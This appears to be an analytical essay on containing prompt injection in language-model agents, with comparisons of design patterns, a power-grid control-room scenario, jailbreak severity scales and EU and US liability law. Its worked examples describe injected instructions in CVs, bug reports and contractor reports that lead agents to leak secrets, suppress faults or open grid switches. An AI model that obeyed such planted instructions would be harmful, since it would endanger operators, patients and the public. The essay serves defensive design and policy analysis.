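| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text, which never reaches the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything | Change the content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for his own document |
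| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, which does the reading | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives | Falsify the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database search |

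The recruiter whose model approved a candidate because of a hidden line in a CV could use map-reduce. A model would read each CV separately and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary code would rank the forms. A candidate could still get the model to exaggerate his experience, but he could already do that by lying in the CV, and he could no longer lower his rivals' scores. But the recruiter would lose anything interesting in a CV that the form has no field for.

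Restricting a model to a few tools doesn't always make it safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only search for files and move them. Each ability is harmless on its own, but a prompt injection could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

Most of the patterns assume the user is honest. Against a hostile user, the simplest protection is to give the model no more access than the user already has. If a shop's chatbot can see only the logged-in customer's orders, a customer who jailbreaks it can't use it to read anyone else's.

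Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications, where designers know in advance which actions the job requires.

### Containment in use in 2026

Companies have begun to include such designs in their products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental feature in the company's toolkit for building agents. The design comes from the paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES gives each piece of text two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for how confidential it is. When the agent combines several texts, the result gets their most restrictive labels. Ordinary code checks the labels before a tool runs.

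In Microsoft's example, an agent answers bug reports that anyone can post to a public software project. An attacker's report includes an instruction to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a reply. If the model follows the instruction, FIDES lets it open the file but marks the session as private from then on. The tool for posting replies accepts only public material, so FIDES blocks the reply.

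Microsoft lists several weaknesses in FIDES. If a developer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats its text as trusted. Once an untrusted report enters a session, everything afterwards counts as untrusted, which can block legitimate work. When Foerster and colleagues adapted the FIDES design to screen-based agents, the isolated agent used almost 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected one because it consulted the planning model again at every step.

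*PACE* (2026) and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) continue research on Hardy's idea by proposing capabilities as a way to control what language-model agents can do.

Anthropic contains its own agents with sandboxes, virtual machines, limits on network connections and classifiers, according to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, which summarizes Anthropic's account from May 2026. It still had incidents, and in some of them data escaped through approved websites. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, since an outsider used permission it had been given for another purpose.

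### Official advice on industrial equipment

Power stations, waterworks and factories use operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. "Safety" here means physical safety, such as preventing an explosion.

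The reason given for this advice is reliability. A model may invent plausible but false information, and an operator who acts on it could damage equipment or create dangerous conditions. The advice would therefore apply even to a model that nobody could jailbreak, so showing that jailbreaks are no worse than software bugs does not answer it.

CISA accepts some uses of AI. It notes that factories and utilities already use simpler predictive models close to the machinery, for instance to detect early signs of a fault. It places language models mainly in the business network, where they can work on data copied from the control network. It prefers designs in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in.

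CISA's voluntary guidance recommends caution with AI that acts on equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises operators to limit such control unless a person is involved in the decisions, and to make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it.

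### A control-room assistant that gives advice

A simplified electricity network shows how much these restrictions can achieve. Three lines supply a town. Each normally carries 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each and nobody loses power. If two are out of service, the third would have to carry 180, so its protective equipment would disconnect it and the whole town would lose power.

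The control room installs a language model to summarise contractors' maintenance reports and recommend which equipment to take out of service. The model runs on the business network and has no connection to the switches. An attacker then gets into a contractor's email account and sends a report containing a hidden instruction.

The instruction could tell the model to leave out a real fault. The operator reads a reassuring summary and never opens the report. Some weeks later the line fails, and the other two carry the load. The company pays for a larger repair, and until it is finished the town has less protection against a second failure. CISA's guidance includes an example about predicting generator faults that mentions only the risk of replacing equipment too early, but an overlooked fault would be worse here.

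The instruction could also produce a false alarm, so that the model recommends disconnecting two lines immediately. The operator would probably refuse, because he can see the load on each line from the network's own sensors and knows that the third line couldn't carry it all. If the model recommended disconnecting only one line, he might well agree, because the request would be plausible and the immediate risk small. The attacker would then have removed the town's spare capacity but could not cause a blackout without a second failure.

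A third possibility is theft. If the model can also send email or open web pages, the instruction could make it send an attacker the network diagrams in its files. CISA considers such documents highly valuable to attackers because they stay useful for years. The control room can prevent the theft by giving the model no way to send anything out.

In each case, the attacker can do serious harm only if something else also goes wrong, such as a mistake by the operator or another fault. The risk is much like that from a bug in ordinary office software, and on the middle position the company could reasonably accept it.

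### The same assistant with authority to switch

Now suppose the company lets the model open and close the switches itself to save time. The model reads the same hidden instruction, that a safety procedure requires two lines to be open. If the model follows it, the third line disconnects and the town loses power within seconds. The operator learns of the outage from the alarms. He can restore power by closing the switches, if the model doesn't open them again and he has kept in practice.

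A worse instruction would be to reconnect a power line while a crew is repairing it. That could kill someone unless the crew had physically locked the switch open.

The spare capacity that protected the town from a faulty line doesn't protect it from a compromised model, because engineers had planned for lines to fail one at a time and the model can disconnect several at once.

Engineers could add an interlock, an ordinary program between the model and the switches. It would refuse any command that left fewer than two lines in service or sent power to a line under repair. An injection could then open at most one line, whatever commands the model sent. Engineers can write and test these rules because the network has few switches and they know which combinations are dangerous. But the interlock covers only dangers that someone thought of. The model might still wear out a switch by opening and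 closing it hundreds of times, unless another rule limited how often the model could act.

CaMeL would help with some requests. If the operator asks the assistant to take line A out of service on the date in the contractor's report, the planning model writes a program that gets the date from the report and then opens the switches for line A. An injection could change the date, perhaps to a cold evening when demand is highest, but it couldn't change which line the program disconnects. If the operator instead asks the assistant to do whatever switching the report requires, the program has to take its commands from the report, so separating planning from reading gives no protection.

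The rule about privileges gives the clearest answer. A contractor can send in reports and ask for a line to be disconnected, but he can't operate the switches, so a model that has read his report shouldn't be able to operate them either. It can go back to being an adviser and pass his request to someone with the authority to decide.

A company that applied the rule would therefore never let the same session read outside reports and control the network. CISA's advice has almost the same result, but the reasoning is different. CISA recommends involving a person because models make mistakes.

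### When the output is the damage

All these designs limit the damage a compromised model can do to the organisation that runs it. They do much less against a jailbreak whose user wants only text, such as working malware, because taking away the model's tools does not make the text any less dangerous. Against these jailbreaks, the developer has to rely on refusals, classifiers and monitoring, or leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

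The middle position therefore fits prompt injection much better than jailbreaks. A hospital can contain the model it uses to read letters, but not a model on someone else's servers that helps a stranger attack the hospital's equipment. The hospital's ordinary defences may limit that attack, though it had no say in the model's release.

### Approving what the screen shows

Many of these designs leave the final decision to a person. Microsoft, for instance, lets developers turn an action that FIDES has blocked into a request for approval. The block follows a fixed rule, but once someone can override it, the protection depends on that person's judgement.

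Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list several ways that asking users to approve a model's actions can fail. Tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and people who find the requests annoying stop reading them. Non-experts tend to rely too much on what software suggests. Even a careful user can miss an attack, because a prompt injection can hide stolen data in an email as characters that the screen doesn't display.

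In the control room, the operator might see a request to open one switch because a line is overheating. If the model took that explanation from the attacker's report, the operator would be judging the request by evidence the attacker supplied. He could judge it better if the screen showed the temperature from a separate sensor. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors. That works for an overheating line, but there may be no sensor for a crack that only the contractor has seen.

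### The usefulness that restrictions remove

People often buy an agent to read something and act on what it finds. A manager might want an assistant to go through her email and deal with each request. The requests come from other people, so an assistant that never acts on other people's text couldn't do the job. She can have it draft replies for her to check, but that saves less time and brings back the problem of approval.

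The loss of usefulness varies greatly between tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to limit an email and calendar assistant only slightly, because the user's request usually determines which actions are needed. A programming assistant loses more because, in the safest design they could find, it receives only a strictly formatted list of what outside code can do, without the examples and explanations that programmers rely on.

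Companies will be tempted to relax such restrictions when a competitor's assistant does more. When the hospital let the model that reads its post also book treatment, an attacker could achieve more with a hostile letter, even though the model hadn't changed. The middle position therefore justifies only a particular set of permissions, and someone has to reassess the system whenever they change.

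## Whether a tolerated risk is a justified one

Someone at the hospital has to decide which permissions its model gets, and therefore how much residual risk patients bear. The argument from tolerated bugs offers that person some reassurance. Two of its premises are that hospitals are right to run flawed software (premise 2) and that a risk no worse than a justified one, with comparable benefits and safeguards, is justified too (premise 4). Both are about what people should accept, but the usual evidence for them is only that people do accept it.

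### What tolerance is evidence of

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies. On that assumption, accident statistics show how much risk people find acceptable. He estimated that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them.

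Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption that people find the risks they tolerate acceptable. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate 30 activities and technologies and say how risky each should be. The respondents generally thought the existing risks were too high. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result is enough to show that people can live with a risk for years without thinking it acceptable.

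Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, makes the same distinction in its guidance. It defines a "tolerable" risk as one that people will live with for the sake of a benefit, provided they are confident that somebody is controlling it properly and will reduce it further when practicable. Bugs in well-maintained flight software meet this definition, but bugs in an unpatched hospital scanner do not, even though the hospital puts up with them.

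Economics explains how software can end up with more bugs than its customers would choose. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson pointed out that people want the software that everyone else uses, so the first company to win a large market tends to keep it. Companies therefore profit from releasing a product early and repairing it later. Buyers also can't easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they are reluctant to pay extra for security. Once a hospital has trained its staff on a product and stored its records in it, switching is expensive, even if the product turns out to have many bugs.

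None of this refutes premise 2, but it makes the present level of bugs poor evidence of how many bugs anyone should accept. A developer who uses that level as a benchmark for a new product may be copying a market failure.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Anderson's best-known example concerns cash machines. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund them or prove that they were mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who could rarely meet it. Banks in those countries became careless and later suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

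Whoever can prevent a loss should also have to pay for it. Prompt injection roughly meets this condition when a company deploys its own model and suffers the resulting theft. Jailbreaks meet it poorly, because if someone uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, the hospital pays for the damage while the developer keeps the subscription fee. Developers therefore have less financial reason to prevent jailbreaks than the harm would justify, although fear of regulation and bad publicity makes up some of the difference.

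The hospital's patients can also complain that nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk. A patient can't realistically refuse to have software read her referral letter, and somebody on the other side of the world who loses power in a cyberattack has never dealt with the model's developer.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since it would also rule out roads and power stations. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more workable test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The risk to a patient probably passes this test if her hospital finds urgent cases faster because a model reads its letters. Whether the risk to the person who loses power passes depends on whether models also help her electricity company find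 and fix its flaws, and on whether she gets any compensation.

Vaccines show how a society can tolerate a risk and compensate the people it harms. Regulators approve vaccines although a few people will have serious reactions, and in the United States a small tax on each dose funds compensation for those people, so everyone who benefits contributes to the cost. No comparable fund exists for people harmed by software or by language models.

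A model's risk adds to that of existing software, so a risk that premise 4 would accept can also push the total over a limit. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested a limit of one death per 10,000 people a year for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. If a plant's equipment already causes a risk of 0.9 in 10,000, a new machine with a risk of 0.2 in 10,000 takes the total over the limit, although it adds far less risk than everyone was already accepting.

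### From O-rings to prompt injection

NASA's space shuttle programme is a well-studied case of an organisation coming to accept a risk by living with it. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981, and after later ones. They used heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk because the repeated fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board.

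The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to treat departures from a safety standard as normal. After each damaged ring, NASA judged the evidence against what it had accepted the time before, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan thought the attention paid to rule-breaking managers after the disaster was misplaced. *Risk in the rules*, in Times Higher Education, reports that she found engineers and managers had together arrived at a view of the problem that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

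The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the disaster were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the same arithmetic that gives an upper bound on a classifier's failure rate, 24 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on model output, especially when models act as agents. He argues that designers have to apply security controls to a model's output because the model is an unreliable component. A company that drops those controls after some months without an attack is reasoning as NASA did. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the concern and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection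 before it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

The comparison is imperfect because NASA departed from a standard it had set itself, whereas many companies that install a model have never written down how many successful injections they would accept. Trusting a system more after it has worked well is also often just learning. The warning sign in Vaughan's account is that NASA kept comparing each decision with the one before. A hospital that plans to install a model to summarise letters can guard against this by recording beforehand what would make it withdraw the model, and by going back to that record when somebody proposes to let the model book treatment.

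Vaughan's idea also casts doubt on premise 2. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu (2015) argues from his own experience that people in the software industry often learn to overlook practices that ought to alarm them. If he is right, some of the tolerance that the argument from tolerated bugs relies on is itself normalised deviance.

### What refusal costs

All these objections apply to the risks of deploying a model, but doing without one does harm too. A hospital that keeps sorting its letters by hand keeps the delays, and some patients get worse while they wait. Those patients didn't consent to the delays either. The order of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from possible attackers, but also from people who were using it to repair software.

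Demanding perfection would be even harder to defend. Locks, banknotes and passports all have weaknesses that their makers can't fully remove. Regulators accept all three because they are useful and because people have other protections, such as police and insurance.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends this reasoning to AI in general. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but were still subject to ordinary methods of control, and argue that keeping AI under control doesn't require drastic policy interventions. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. For example, email filters can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, but a model often can't detect the fraud when the request is only for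 a polite email.

That is sensible advice for hospitals and email providers, who have to defend themselves against every kind of attacker. But it has Anderson's problem as a guide for developers, because the people who pay for the outside defences earn nothing from the model. It also works better for phishing than for a newly discovered flaw in a water pump, which the owner may be unable to patch.

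These replies refute the view that a model should not be deployed if it has any flaw that can't be removed. But a regulator who accepts them still has to decide how much risk to allow and what to compare that risk with.

### Three ways to set the bar

An absolute bar, such as the limit of one death in 10,000, sets a level of harm that nobody may exceed, whatever anyone else does. AI developers have adopted something similar in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer names in advance the capabilities that could enable serious harm and adds safeguards once a model has them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But most of these thresholds describe a capability in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety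 Index Summer 2026* criticizes company frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions, which leaves a company considerable room to interpret its own limit.

A marginal bar counts only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Anthropic appealed to such a bar in June 2026 when it argued that Fable 5 was comparable to models already on sale. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) also applies one: it requires certain protections against theft for unreleased weights, but exempts any model weaker than an available open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one for free.

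A replacement bar requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. French railway engineers have long used a similar rule for signalling systems. The new system must be at least as good overall as the old one, but some parts can be worse if others make up for them.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a developer sells a model that helps manufacturers find flaws in infusion pumps and wants to replace it with a stronger version. Both versions can be jailbroken. Suppose also that everyone agrees on the following figures, though in practice nobody could know them. Each year, jailbreaks of the old version help with four serious attacks on hospitals, and criminals carry out a fifth with free open-weight models. If the developer releases the new version and retires the old one, criminals will use the new one for all five attacks and for a sixth that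 they couldn't carry out before.

- **Absolute bar.** The government allows each model to help with at most two attacks a year. The new version helps with six, so the developer has to prevent four of them before release.
- **Replacement bar.** The old version helped with four attacks, so the developer has to prevent two.
- **Marginal bar.** Hospitals will suffer six attacks instead of five. If the government allows a model to add one attack a year, the developer can release it as it is.

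If manufacturers also use the new version to repair flaws that would otherwise have led to three other attacks a year, releasing it causes one extra attack and prevents three, so hospitals face two fewer attacks overall. Under either the absolute or the replacement bar, it would stay off the market and hospitals would be less safe, unless whoever applies the bar also counts the attacks prevented.

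The marginal bar has the opposite fault. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds one attack on a hospital a year and prevents none, all five models pass, and the yearly total doubles from five to ten. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Vaughan found the same mechanism at NASA, but here it is spread over several companies. The Forum also notes that under a fixed baseline, a careful developer could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and it leaves the choice between the two open.

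Each developer can also excuse itself by pointing to the others. In July 2026 the safety non-profit FAR.AI began publishing how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents the results under the heading that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker will choose whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak, so the developer of a well-protected model can correctly say that protecting it further would achieve little. The developer of the weakest model can't say this, but it can argue that attackers would otherwise use open-weight models, and the developers of those models can make the same argument about one another's.

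The marginal bar makes little sense for prompt injection. A hidden instruction that works on another hospital's model doesn't by itself let an attacker into this hospital's model, so weaknesses in other products don't excuse weaknesses in this one. The replacement bar is the natural choice if the model takes over an existing job. If the model only adds a feature, there is nothing to compare it with, and the hospital needs to set its own limit on the risk.

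For models that can cause deaths, the most defensible approach is probably to set a fixed limit on total harm and use marginal comparisons below that limit to decide which risks to reduce first. The Health and Safety Executive works in a similar way. It normally treats a risk above its limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and it requires companies to keep reducing risks below the limit until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

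### Grading jailbreaks as engineers grade bugs

Developers and officials can't apply any of these standards until they can describe how serious a particular jailbreak is. Software engineers use CVSS scores to rate the severity of vulnerabilities, and the dispute over Fable 5 led to several attempts at an equivalent for jailbreaks.

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026 after working on it with partner companies. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops there. The assessor may raise the final level but not lower it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical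 new flaw in widely used software.

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, an assessor gives four scores from zero to three, two for how severe the jailbreak is and two for how likely attackers are to find and use it. The total becomes a rating from low to critical. A top score for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. This score also limits how high or low the overall rating can go, so a useless technique can't be rated critical just because it is widely known. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

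CNAS proposed its axes in June 2026 for use by the US government. They overlap with the other two sets but aren't limited to hacking.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's CJS | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak gives an attacker? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
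| Does it work for a single reply or a long task? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort does an attack take once the attacker knows the technique? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
| How easily can others get the technique? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |

Anthropic illustrates its scale with the Log4Shell flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored high for capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the score depends on what other tools can already do.

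A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix first, since there is little point in blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere. But it means the grade measures only what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. As those tools improve, an equally powerful jailbreak will get a lower grade, even if hospitals are suffering more attacks. A regulator could therefore see only low grades in a year when the total danger had grown. Tom's Hardware makes a milder point, that a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028.

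An older scoring system shows how much a jailbreak's score depends on which factors are measured. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the security firm 0DIN, rates a jailbreak out of ten, with 25% of the score based on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on the quality of the answers. A technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, gets 1.5 points for vendors, 1.05 for models, 2 for subjects and 2.4 for quality, a total of 6.95.

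0DIN's score goes up when a technique works on more companies' models. On Anthropic's scale, the score for capability gain goes down when the same help is widely available elsewhere. A technique like the Amazon one could therefore look serious by one method and trivial by the other, although nobody disputes what it does.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws, including the EPSS predictions, which are based on records of real attacks. Jailbreaks have no comparable public record, so for now the "likelihood" half of the Forum's rating depends mostly on experts' judgement.

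Neither industry scale covers help with biology, and neither is designed for prompt injection. Microsoft's approach suits injection better. According to Kumari, Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automatic actions by the system, rather than by the technique. That works well after an attack, but developers can't use it to choose which jailbreak to fix before one.

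### Who assigns the grade

A severity scale settles little if the parties can't agree on who applies it, and at present the developer usually does. AI Frontiers reports, partly from FAR.AI's experience of testing models for leading companies, that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how serious they are, decide themselves when to update the safeguards and don't promise to act. Software makers often score their own flaws too, but an outsider with a copy of the software can check a CVSS score. Checking a score for a hosted model requires the developer's permission to attack the model, and often an unprotected version for comparison.

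Anthropic presents its scale as a common language for companies and governments and has invited criticism. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the scale as a bid to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow. The suspicion is fair, because a scale based on capability gain favours the argument Anthropic had used to defend itself. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's version strikingly similar, and Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. But CNAS, which does not sell models, also wants officials to treat a jailbreak as less serious if it unblocks only abilities that people already have.

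CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the NSA, reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it. The grade would determine the response, from a patch, through identity checks for users, to withdrawal of the model. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Testing would at least come before the order, whereas in June 2026 much of the published testing came afterwards. Politics could still affect the grading, since the administration could be in a dispute with the company whose model it was assessing.

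*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, goes further by having government agencies set hazard levels for AI models, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens, and specify safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do, so outsiders would judge whether the companies met an absolute standard. The proposal's weak point is the hazard scale, which the agencies would have six months to publish. Nuclear regulators can start from how much radioactive material a building holds, but nobody has an equally simple measure for a model.

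### What European law now asks of software and AI

The European Union has begun to set legal conditions for tolerating software flaws. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may sell them only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", on the basis of a risk assessment, and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules.

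The Act therefore permits the undiscovered bugs in premise 1 but forbids the sale of products with known bugs that attackers could exploit. Language models don't fit easily into either category. A developer may know of no working jailbreak and still be confident that testers will find one within days. If this general weakness counts as a known vulnerability, hardly any product that contains a language model could be sold. If only specific, reported jailbreaks count, a developer can comply by fixing each one as it is reported. The reference to a risk assessment makes the lenient reading more likely, but regulators and courts have not yet decided. The Act covers an online service only where a product depends on it, so it may not cover a model that people use only through a website.

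The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume either point if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a hacker exploited the defect, and it can also be liable for failing to supply a security update.

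This is a real improvement for a patient whom a compromised model harms. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a court would probably consider whether the manufacturer had used the available ways to contain the model. Most countries let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but that defence looks unpromising for prompt injection because the problem is so well known.

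The Directive does much less about jailbreaks. A victim of malware that a stranger wrote with a jailbroken model would have to show that a defect in the model caused the loss, and the Directive doesn't count information as a product. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for damage to property used solely for business, so a hospital that spent millions recovering from such an attack would get nothing.

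Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets security requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in the supply of water and electricity, and systems that screen job applicants. Such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording fits a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV better than a user who jailbreaks his own assistant. The security measures have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the law doesn't require them to stop every attack.

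These duties were to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and power supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, companies can install such systems without meeting Article 15, though other laws still apply.

### The American argument over liability

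American law leaves more of the cost with the customer. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for flaws or cap damages at a small sum, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Delta Air Lines has tested those limits by suing CrowdStrike over a faulty 2024 update that Delta says cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped its liability at a few million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the lawsuit proceed, including a claim of gross negligence.

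The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed making companies liable for insecure software if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and giving some protection from lawsuits to those that followed recognised secure methods. The administration accepted that even the best security programmes can't prevent every vulnerability. Congress has not enacted the proposal, which critics feared would burden small firms and volunteers who write open-source code. They also feared that courts would struggle to decide which precautions were reasonable.

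AI may become subject to product liability before ordinary software does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death. Later that year Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products under federal law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* identifies a gap in liability for military AI, where legal protections designed for makers of conventional weapons can also shield AI companies, even from responsibility for failures they should have foreseen.

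A rule based on reasonable precautions would suit language models fairly well, because a company could follow it without building a model that resists every attack. The company could still lose a case if an ordinary permission check would have stopped a hidden instruction, but it could win if nobody had known how to prevent the jailbreak at issue.
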